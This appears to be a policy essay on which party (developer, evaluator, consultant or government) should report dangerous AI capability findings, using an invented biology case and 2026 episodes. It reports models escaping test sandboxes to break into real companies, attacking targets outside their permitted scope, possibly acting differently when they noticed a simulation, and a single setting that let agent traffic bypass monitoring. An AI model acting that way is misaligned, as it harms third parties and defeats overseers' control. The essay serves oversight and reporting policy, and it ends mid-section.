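# Which actor should report dangerous AI capability findings

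## Who holds which part of a dangerous capability finding

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a model, they usually test whether it could break into computer networks, escape human control, or help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. They often bring in outside organisations to run some of these tests. When a test gives a worrying result, someone has to decide whether to tell a government and who should do it.

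Developers have so far mostly decided for themselves whether to report dangerous capability findings. One company's published safety policy says it will "aim to share relevant information" with government if a model reaches a critical capability level, the company judges the risk to the public material and unmitigated, and sharing would help safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores such policies, gave this one 50% for sharing evaluation results, noting that the company decides what any message to government contains.

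A legal duty to report could replace that discretion, but one actor rarely has all the relevant knowledge. The developer has the model and the full test record, an outside tester may have the result, and a specialist may be the only person who can interpret it.

### Findings and incidents

A capability finding is evidence, usually from a test, that a model can do something that could cause severe harm, whether or not any harm has occurred. A safety incident is an event that has already happened. If testers build a sealed copy of a company's network and a model breaks into it without human help, they have a capability finding. An incident occurred in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models got round limits on their internet access during internal testing and compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

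In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) list what developers should report. They put deaths, injuries, damage to infrastructure and near misses under one heading, and evidence that a system can deceive people, attack computers or help with weapons under another. They also point out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection with more than 2,000 reports at the time, covers only tangible harms from deployed systems, so it excludes findings about unreleased models.

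An incident usually also produces a finding. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, showed what those models could do. But a finding may never lead to an incident, and it should not if the developer acts on it in time. Most current laws nevertheless use incidents as the trigger for reporting.

Findings are also harder to interpret. The logs will normally show whether a model entered somebody's servers, but judging whether a model gives an amateur "substantial" help depends on how much help counts and what it is compared with, so two competent people can disagree about the same result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that organisations differ widely on what makes a capability dangerous and often leave the threshold unstated.

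### An invented case

The following case is invented so that every reporting rule can be applied to the same facts. A developer has trained a model and plans to release it in four weeks. It pays a testing company, under a confidentiality agreement, to check the model for biological risk. The testers find that the model gives novices substantial help with a dangerous biological task. They have no senior biologist on staff, so they hire one, who signs a confidentiality agreement with them. The biologist reads the transcripts and judges the result serious. The developer's safety team reads the testers' report and judges the result minor, because it expects the safeguards in the released product to block most of the help. No harm has occurred.

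All of them may be acting in good faith. They have seen different things.

### What each party can see

The developer has more information than any other actor. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) note that frontier companies hold the data, logs and model access that evaluation needs. The companies therefore largely control what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. In the invented case, only the developer knows how well its safeguards work and the results of its earlier internal tests.

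The developer still has blind spots. It normally lacks inside access to rival models, so it may not know whether its result is unusual. Brundage and colleagues add that developers have limited ability to foresee how the outside world will use their systems, and that close-knit teams tend to rationalize away warnings. The finder, meaning whoever first obtains the evidence, may also be a junior employee whose managers disagree. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning, because the US aviation regulator let Boeing certify 96% of the parts itself. Among the Boeing employees who were meant to represent the regulator, 39% said in internal surveys that they felt undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported a safety concern.

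An evaluator is an outside body that tests the model, under contract, by agreement or as part of a government. The developer largely decides what a private evaluator can see. Black-box access means sending the model questions and reading its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, and white-box access includes the internal numbers that make up the model. Brundage and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only black-box access. Evaluators rarely if ever saw training data or even basic documents on how the developer had trained and deployed the model, and very few saw the developer's internal test results.

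Outside evaluators also have little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got one week. They also report that METR, a non-profit evaluator, had to rely on an attestation from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. An evaluator can learn very little from such an attestation about why the two sets of results agree.

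These limits bias a finding in opposite directions. The worst behaviour a test finds is only a lower bound on what the model can do, so a week of questions probably understates the danger. But evaluators often test a version of the model with its refusals removed. That is the right way to measure raw ability, though a poor guide to what the public will get. Without data on the safeguards, the testers in the invented case can say that the model helps novices, but not whether the developer is right that the released product will not help them.

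Access improved for a few evaluators during 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two visits in which evaluators worked inside a developer. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found, among other flaws, that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring entirely. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI, but they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The heads of both companies have since promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. Such access would close much of the gap, though the two visits dealt with monitoring and agent behaviour and provide little evidence of how a biology tester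 would fare.

An evaluator that works for several companies may be better able than any developer to compare their models, and Brundage and colleagues count this among the main benefits of outside review. Developers have reason to be nervous about it, since an evaluator could unintentionally pass knowledge from one rival to another. The testers in the invented case might know that a competitor's model gives novices the same help, which directly affects how alarming the result is, but their contract with the competitor might forbid them to mention it.

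A consultant is a specialist hired to advise on part of a risk. The biologist probably sees less of the model than anyone else in the story, because she gets only some transcripts, selected by the people who hired her and perhaps with sensitive passages removed. She contributes judgment about the subject. Kolt and colleagues include independent domain experts in their reporting scheme for this reason, and look especially for people who know a field in which government lacks expertise. She can tell whether the model helped with a hard or an easy part of the task, but not whether the transcripts are typical.

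Government evaluators have had some of the deepest access to AI models. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and developers fixed problems that the two institutes found. In some cases, the evaluators also saw the model's step-by-step reasoning and internal documents. The British institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while the American one has far fewer resources. Despite its resources, the British institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both institutes depend on developers' cooperation. Government evaluators may also lack the power to act on what they find, so they might have to pass a biological finding to a biosecurity agency.

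Independent researchers can usually test a model only after its release, with the same access as any customer. Safety filters hide some of what the model can do, and query limits can keep researchers from gathering enough data. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats. In the invented case, no independent researcher could have made the finding, because the model has not been released.

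### The authority, the affected party and the public

"Disclosure" can mean telling any of three recipients, and a rule that suits one may be wrong for another.

The authority is a public body with the power to act on the report. Kolt and colleagues want it to have good information security, technical competence, legal powers and independence, and they suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might each take the reports in their own field. The affected party is whoever the danger threatens or harms. After an incident, this is often a company that can be identified and contacted, such as Hugging Face. A finding may have no such party. If a model can help with a biological attack, for example, everybody is at risk. The public includes journalists, customers and investors, as well as anyone who would like to misuse the model.

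Someone who tells one of them may still owe a report to another. A report to a regulator does not warn a company whose servers an AI agent has entered, and a paragraph in a public document at launch gives an agency no time to prepare. Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI therefore treats publication and escalation as separate questions. For publication, Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter, with a narrow right for the developer to remove sensitive material. Quarterly reports may suit a continuing review of a company's practices, but they would be too infrequent to help an authority that has four weeks before a release. Publishing detailed transcripts of a biological test could also help someone cause harm.

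Other developers may also need to know, since their models may have the same ability. Kolt and colleagues propose giving these developers information on risks and safeguards only if they contribute reports of their own, and giving commercially sensitive training details only to government.

### Ways to assign the duty

Lawmakers can distribute a duty to tell the authority in several ways, and the invented case comes out differently under each:

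- Under a *sole duty*, only the developer must report. The testers and the biologist have no obligation, and if the law relies on the developer's own view of the risk, the authority hears nothing.
- Under a *relay duty*, the outsider must tell the developer, which must then tell the authority. (The same arrangement can bind a company that deploys a model and must tell the company that provides it.) The testers have already done their part, and the message stops with the team that thinks it minor.
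- Under a *parallel duty*, developer and outsider must each report. The authority gets both readings of the result and has to spend time on both.
- Under a *backstop duty*, the outsider must report only if the developer has failed to. The testers wait for a deadline and need some means of learning whether the developer has met it.
- A *clearinghouse* is a single office that takes reports from any finder, sorts them and passes them to those who can act, an idea from computer security that divides the participants into finders, coordinators and defenders. The biologist could write to it herself.

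The backstop has support in a September paper by Charnock and colleagues on evaluators working inside companies. They would make a senior employee answerable for the developer's response to findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, and to government if the other mechanisms failed. They propose involving government once such assessments have matured. They also warn that many of the events meant to trigger a review are visible only from inside the developer. A backstop duty has the same weakness, because an outsider cannot easily know that a report was due but never sent.

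A rule must specify what triggers a report as well as who makes it. In the invented case, a sole duty would work quite well if the law made a certain test result reportable whatever anyone thought of it. A parallel duty would work badly if each party had to report only what it considered serious and the testers, lacking a biologist, had never formed a view. The disagreement over whether the help is serious or minor matters most where the law leaves the trigger to judgment. Since the pass marks for findings are unsettled, it is hard to see how the law could avoid relying on judgment entirely.

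### Who has the strongest incentive

The developer has an incentive to know about a danger, but not the same incentive to tell anyone. Its incentive to know is therefore not enough reason to give it the duty to report.

The developer gains the most from knowing what its model can do. Brundage and colleagues list the benefits of outside scrutiny for the company itself: it can catch problems before they become expensive, win over cautious customers and provide evidence of care if a case goes to court. Disclosing a finding, however, can delay a launch, expose trade secrets, and bring bad press or legal trouble. Brundage and colleagues also describe a structural conflict of interest in which companies press their safety teams to narrow a review or sign off early. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) consider this conflict at an earlier stage,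 when the tests are designed. They weigh it against the information and skill the work demands, and divide the work among governments, contractors, grant-funded outsiders and the companies.

However, the developer's losses depend on whether its rivals must also report. A company that reports alone gives its rivals an advantage, and requiring every developer to report would remove much of that advantage. This is an argument for making reporting compulsory, but it does not by itself show that only the developer should have to report.

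Outsiders have no launch to protect, so a report harms them less directly, but they could lose their relationship with the developer. Evaluators need developers' goodwill to see the next model, and some need their money. Brundage and colleagues think this can lead evaluators to soften their conclusions. They point to Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

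| Party | Gains by speaking | Loses by speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Government help with the danger; a record of care if harm follows | Launch time, trade secrets, reputation; possible legal exposure |
| Contracted evaluator | A name for independence; proof that it gave warning | Future work and access; possible suit for breach of contract |
| Consultant | Professional standing | Future commissions; possible suit over confidentiality |
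| Government evaluator | Brings in agencies that can act | Goodwill on which voluntary access depends |
| Independent researcher | Credit and publication | Access to the model; possible legal threats |

Some of the losses in the right-hand column are easier to remove than others. A safe harbour, a legal or contractual promise that nobody will punish or sue a person for reporting in good faith, deals with the lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing on legal protections before an embedded assessment begins. A safe harbour would not stop a developer from quietly hiring a different evaluator next time. To prevent that, someone other than the developer would have to pay the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues consider insurers, a pool run by a regulator and a levy on the industry, but do not yet recommend any of them because there is little evidence on how well such schemes work.

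## GPT-6 Astra: a cyber finding held by the developer and by government evaluators

In August 2026 OpenAI found that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be able to break into well-defended computer systems without human help. No harm had occurred, and OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, so this was a capability finding rather than an incident. Over the next four months a private testing firm and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published their own evidence about the model.

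### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI grades dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, a company policy from 2023. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI's earlier models had reached "High", the level below.

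OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had reached that conclusion "last night", after several days of tests and expert assessments, so the public heard within about a day. OpenAI cited no legal duty and gave transparency as its reason for the announcement. It mentioned governments only as future partners, writing that it would work with "relevant government agencies" to test the model. It may have briefed officials privately beforehand, but the announcement does not indicate that it did.

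An official who read the announcement would have learned that Astra might have crossed a threshold and that OpenAI was pausing internal work that fell short of its new security controls. The announcement gave no test scores or release date. On 18 August OpenAI referred again to "preliminary evidence" about Astra in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI published the evidence on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), which designated Astra as Critical. In tests supervised by OpenAI's own experts, the model had broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the computer underneath. It had also turned an ordinary user account on a hardened operating system into one with full control. OpenAI named no government recipient for these findings. It declined that day to say when the broadly available version would come out, according to Axios' *OpenAI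 to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and began a phased release two days later. An agency that relied on public statements therefore had 27 days between the first warning and the release, almost the same as the four weeks in the invented case, but it could not have known how long it had.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the long safety document it publishes alongside a new model. The card included results from outside testers, among them AISI, which had examined Astra before release, so part of the British government knew something about the model before the public did. Neither OpenAI nor AISI has mentioned any legal obligation on OpenAI to take part, and AISI describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as "voluntary collaborations".

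Astra found previously unknown flaws in real products, and OpenAI also reported them to the products' maintainers. Irregular, the private security firm that tested Astra, was doing the same with the flaws it had found. So a capability finding can have identifiable affected parties, at least in cybersecurity. But a maintainer who receives a report about one flaw learns much less than an authority needs to know, which is that a model can now find such flaws in many products.

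The safeguards section of the system card is a public summary of an internal OpenAI report, and it omits information that could help attackers. OpenAI mentions its Safety Advisory Group and its leadership as users of the internal report, but no government. Withholding such details from the public is sensible, but an authority would probably want the full report, and OpenAI was free to decide whether to send it.

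Irregular's results are a good argument for making the developer report. On one set of tests against real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on hardened targets. If the law had required a report only when an outside tester found that a model met the definition, Irregular might reasonably have stayed silent. OpenAI had the additional evidence from its own experts.

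### What AISI added

AISI published a separate report on 28 September. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the simulations used a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters meant to block hacking) switched off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on.

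OpenAI's Critical designation concerned how capable Astra is at breaking into systems, while AISI's report concerned whether Astra keeps to the targets it is allowed to attack when given a hacking challenge. The report partly repeated an earlier AISI result, which OpenAI had already disclosed in the system card. Astra had gone beyond its allowed targets in 60 of 499 runs, or about 12%, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. OpenAI had added that AISI was running further experiments.

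AISI's September report was more useful for its comparison of Astra with older models, because the result was the opposite of what OpenAI had told the public. In its post of 1 September, OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date" and said it was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol went after off-limits targets 56% of the time and Astra never did. But in AISI's simulations, Astra overstepped more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. The results may both be right, since the tests differed, and AISI warned that Astra might have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Still, an authority that heard only from OpenAI could have seen only the reassuring comparison.

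OpenAI deserves some credit for putting AISI's unflattering result in its own system card and for adding a caution on 9 September that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. However, its summary of AISI's test included no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers could not see that the ranking had reversed. A parallel duty therefore looks better than a relay duty in this case, even though OpenAI did relay the finding.

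The overlap had a small drawback. Anyone who reads both documents finds rates of 12% and 29.2% for what looks like the same behaviour and has to work out what changed between the experiments. A regulator could ask AISI to explain the difference if it had a few such reports, but would struggle to do this for hundreds.

AISI returned to the original cyber finding on 1 December. GPT-6 Astra and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a simulated company network in every completed run, although its builders had given it strong defences and had not deliberately included a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists three caveats: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, the result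 independently supports OpenAI's decision to classify Astra as Critical.

It also appeared almost three months after Astra's release. OpenAI had told the public about its suspicion within a day. A reporting rule that required an outside body to confirm the danger first would have delayed the warning until it was too late to affect the release.

However, the British government could do more with the finding than OpenAI could. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had helped review the security design of the simulated network, published a warning alongside AISI's report. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC advised organisations to take systems offline if they did not need to be on the internet, and to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. The Prime Minister had the findings before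 publication, according to the Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, from TRT Haber. By then GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the product on sale had stricter safeguards. The developer and the testers in the invented case disagree in much the same way.

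### Claude Mythos Preview

AISI had already published a similar finding in spring 2026. It tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April and reported a significant improvement in multi-step attacks. The simulated network in that test was small and weakly defended, so the result was less alarming than the one in December.

AISI tested models from competing companies on the same tasks. Mythos Preview passed an average of 68.6% of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, compared with 48.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports those scores alongside 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI tested within weeks. A private evaluator's contracts might have forbidden publishing that comparison, but AISI could publish it, so other governments could see that more than one developer's models now had the ability.

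It is harder to establish what Anthropic told governments on its own initiative. AISI's test means that a British body had access to the model by April. In the United States, Anthropic had had a testing agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, since 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, by early May the Trump administration was reportedly considering a compulsory review of models before release, and the reports cited Mythos as the catalyst. The administration clearly knew enough to be worried, but none of this shows when Anthropic first raised the danger or which official it told. Voluntary conversations may leave no dated record of the kind a legal duty to report would normally produce, which makes it difficult to judge whether a company spoke up promptly.

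### Testing by the US government

CAISI extended its testing agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs, so all five leading American developers now take part. CAISI said at the time that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers often give it versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other parts of government can join the tests and give feedback through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

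In principle, this arrangement solves much of the problem of divided knowledge. Government testers see the raw model before release, and a biologist or cyber specialist from another agency can review the results without signing a contract with the developer. It is unclear how far the arrangement worked for Astra. The blog post *gpt 6 astra goes critical and openai keeps the key* (2026) reports that the US government was among the model's first testers. This is plausible given the agreement, but the post alone is weak evidence.

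The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI has no permanent basis in law. Members of Congress had drafted bills to give it one, but none had passed by May. Federal testing remained voluntary after an executive order on advanced AI in June. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finalised a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes participation as voluntary. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not disclose the document, the measures the tests would use or when companies would start. OpenAI made its first announcement about Astra on 7 August. Outsiders could not tell whether the framework applied to Astra or what OpenAI would have been asked to do under it.

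Critics object to this secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that people must not accept high-stakes AI outputs "entirely on the basis of institutional faith". The same complaint applies to a government test whose results outsiders cannot see.

There are reasonable grounds for secrecy. Detailed results can help attackers, and developers would probably hesitate to hand over models without safeguards if they expected every result to become public. But secrecy also means the public could not find out if CAISI failed to pass on a dangerous finding, or if it passed one on and nobody acted. Publishing the number of serious findings and how long they took to pass on would reveal very little to an attacker.

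### When the evaluator is part of the state

When a government does the testing, the authority already has the result, so the reporting question may seem to disappear. The December report on Astra is the best evidence for this view. AISI's finding reached the Prime Minister and was published with advice from the national cyber agency, and no confidentiality agreement with a private tester prevented either.

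The most obvious problem with the argument is that submission is voluntary. AISI and CAISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer lets them, so a company with a worrying internal result could withhold the model from both. Open-weight models are an exception because anyone can download and run them, but only after release, when a warning is less useful. In July AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of one such model, Kimi K3, and concluded that it trailed the leading American models in cyber capability.

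Testers may also have access for too short a time to form a view. AISI could not complete some of its planned tests on whether Astra can evade monitoring, and it said in the system card that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. The developer would still have had to report anything AISI had no time to find.

A further difficulty is that a government consists of many bodies with different jobs, and a finding given to one may not reach the others that need it. CAISI's announcement describes information-sharing and regular feedback between agencies, but no obligation to send a dangerous result to a particular agency by a particular time. Results from classified tests can go only to people with clearance, which could exclude a state health department or the operator of a power grid. A British finding also does not automatically reach the US government. AISI often publishes its work,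 which helps, but the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology says in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the institute's regular Trends Report is not intended to make policy recommendations, so somebody else has to decide what to do about the findings.

A state evaluator also has interests of its own. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and two lawsuits were still unresolved in May. Collin Burns left as CAISI's director four days into the job, after White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic. A developer in Anthropic's position might hesitate to volunteer bad news to the same government. AISI has also had to disclose unsanctioned actions by models in its own tests, so a government evaluator can have its own incidents to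 report.

Suppose AISI replaced the private testing company in the invented case. A government would have the finding as soon as the testers did, and they could ask a biologist in another department to read the transcripts. The developer could still decline to submit the model. If it submitted the model, the voluntary arrangement would not oblige it to delay release while officials decided whether the result was serious. AISI would also need to know which biosecurity agency to tell, how soon, and whether its understanding with the developer allowed it to hand over the transcripts.

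## The 2026 test breaches: what the contractor, the developers and the affected companies disclosed

AISI used only simulated networks when it measured how often Astra overstepped its limits, but other tests in 2026 reached real ones. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* (2026) describes disclosures about OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, all made within three weeks in late July and early August. The disclosure about Google came in September.

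Most of the organisations involved have published some account of these events, so readers can work out roughly who knew first and whom they told.

### One testing firm and four developers

Irregular, the security firm that later tested Astra, has about 35 employees but is one of the few specialist providers of advanced security tests for AI models, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. It builds simulated company networks and sets each model a "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model must break in and find a hidden piece of information.

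Anthropic and OpenAI say their models' instructions ruled out internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular left the connection open. In one scenario, the name Irregular had invented for the target matched a real website. Some models failed to reach the simulated target, found the real site and attacked it.

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and two days later Anthropic began checking its own tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs, which turned up three incidents by 24 July. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic found the problem before its contractor, Irregular, did. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and reached a database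 holding several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

Irregular then told its other clients. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular notified it on 29 July, two days after Irregular heard from Anthropic. Meta says it also learned of its case from Irregular, and Google heard at the end of the month.

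Some reports simplify this sequence. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, says that Irregular told all four developers in late July. That fits three of them, but Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until Anthropic's own review. Anthropic then told Irregular, which told the other developers, whereas a relay duty assumes that the outsider finds the danger and tells the developer.

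The table gives the dates for these four cases, for the Hugging Face breach, and for a separate set of tests at AISI. "Not stated" means the public accounts do not include the date.

| Event | Discovery | Notice to developer | Notice to affected company | Notice to authorities | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models in Irregular's tests, from April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | Anthropic was the finder; it told Irregular on 27 July | 27 July, though one of the three was hard to reach | Not stated | 30 July |
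| OpenAI model in Irregular's tests, date not stated | Irregular, date not stated | 29 July | Yes, date not stated | Not stated | 4 August |
| Meta model in Irregular's tests | Irregular, date not stated | Late July | Not stated | Not stated | 5 August |
| Google model in Irregular's tests, May | Irregular, date not stated | End of July | Yes, date not stated | Yes, by Google's account; body and date not stated | 18 September, after a press report |
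| OpenAI models at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July | OpenAI made the link after contacting Hugging Face | 20 July, when OpenAI identified its agents | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Anthropic models in AISI's tests, from 25 July | AISI, 28 July | OpenAI on 3 August; Anthropic not stated | Yes, date not stated | AISI is part of the British government | 4 August |

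Disclosure to authorities is the least documented. In mid-August, The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* noted that neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they had told regulators. They may have done so privately, but as with Mythos, there is no public record of it.

It is also hard to tell who warned the affected companies. Only Anthropic clearly says that it did so itself. Google and Irregular both say they "ensured" that the affected parties knew (three entities, in Google's case), and OpenAI says the affected parties had been notified but not by whom. (Irregular's post gives no dates, but it does say that the third parties had been told, which The Record criticised it for omitting.) A rule should probably make either the contractor or the developer responsible for the warning, so that neither can assume the other has given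 it.

A company that hears in late July about a break-in from April may already have deleted the evidence. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. EDRM asks its readers whether they could reconstruct such an event from their own logs, and whether those logs would still exist when needed.

### What only the contractor could see

Each developer could examine its own models' transcripts. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 it reviewed. To a company looking only at its own runs, a result that rare looks like an accident.

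Four of Irregular's clients had the same accident. Constantin argues that one faulty test environment is a problem of supplier management, whereas four developers separately losing control of their models would be evidence about the models' abilities. For weeks, the public had read about the cases as separate breakouts. An authority that received four unconnected reports could easily have made the same mistake and investigated four developers before it looked at their shared contractor.

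The affected company also needed to know about the pattern of attacks across models. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, different models attacked the real domain that shared the invented name, in tests involving "a few" of Irregular's customers. A developer that contacted the site's owner could describe only what its own model had done, so only Irregular was in a position to give the owner a full list of the attacks.

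Irregular could also compare models from different developers, which no single developer could have done. It wrote that the site lacked several common protections, so most frontier models could easily exploit it and the incident provided little information about any particular model. This is a capability finding about the whole industry, drawn from several clients' confidential tests. Irregular had an interest in making the episode sound unremarkable, so its comparison needs checking.

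However, Irregular's account of the pattern was unreliable in at least one respect. It said the issue came from a single evaluation scenario and that the later disclosures were "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different scenario, and they look very different: an attack on a company with the wrong name, a malicious package on a public registry, and a scan of roughly 9,000 targets that ended in a break-in. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared root cause does not make a single incident. He is right, because the open internet connection explains how the models got out, but an authority would still need to know how many organisations they entered and what they took.

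An authority that heard only from Irregular would have undercounted the attacks, while one that heard only from the developers might have missed the common cause. The reports overlapped, but having both would have guarded against these errors, which is the strongest argument from these events for a parallel duty to report.

Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that on 7 August the company declined to say whether any clients beyond OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had had the same problem. It had notified Google, a fourth affected client, about a week earlier. In a post on 14 August, Irregular said it had timed its own report to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google did not comment publicly until five weeks later, so a reader of the post would naturally have concluded that only the three named clients were affected.

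The company may have had a duty to Google to stay silent. But it was the only organisation that knew how far the problem extended, and it was waiting for its clients to disclose first, even though one of them had decided not to.

Irregular was also slow to find the problem, and it gives two reasons. Tests of hacking ability fill the logs with behaviour that looks like an attack, so ordinary monitoring tools flag nearly everything, and the stray attacks occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Clients also usually want results within 48 to 72 hours. Both reasons are plausible, though Anthropic found all three of its incidents within two days of starting to look. Anthropic had the advantage of knowing what to search for, but Irregular could have searched for unexpected connections to the outside world, which are easier to define than suspicious behaviour in general.

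### Google's decision not to publish

Google confirmed its three cases on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them. Gemini had entered the systems of three companies in May. In one case it guessed the password of a real company whose name matched the fictional target's. In the other two it found credentials in public online repositories and used them.

Google had known for about seven weeks. It had not thought public disclosure necessary because the models did not damage the companies, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, added that the model had stopped in all three instances and that Google had made sure the three companies knew. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that a spokesperson said Google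 had also notified authorities.

Google's defence has some merit. If its account is accurate, it told the two recipients that could act on the information. The public could do little about a guessed password at an unnamed company, and a detailed public report might have helped attackers identify a business with poor security. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts for a similar reason.

The first problem is that Google's test for reporting depends on damage. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena had criticised that test in July, before anyone outside knew about the Gemini breaches. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), they argue that reporting should depend on whether the information would change what government or the public understands about the risk, and that waiting for harm defeats the purpose. A commercial model that breaks into three companies during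 a supposedly sealed test would easily meet their standard for reporting but not Google's. Google also judged for itself whether any damage had occurred.

Gemini stopped, which is useful evidence. Anthropic reported that the oldest of its three models recognised that a system was real and carried on, while only the newest stopped on its own. The company warned against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. Google had three more cases from a competing model, but researchers could not consider them.

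Constantin complains that the public learned about one supplier's fault through four announcements spread over seven weeks. Google's silence mattered because Irregular was refusing to say whether other clients were affected, and other organisations that relied on Irregular had good reason to want to know.

Arnold and Llerena also point out that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that do not. Disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic led Senator Bernie Sanders to demand that both pause development. Google avoided that attention until September. There is no evidence that it kept quiet for this reason, but it benefited from doing so under a voluntary system.

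Google's reasons justify withholding the affected companies' names and the technical details, but not the fact that the breaches had happened. A short statement in early August could have disclosed that Gemini had entered three real systems during Irregular's tests and that the companies knew, without exposing any of them.

### The victim spoke first

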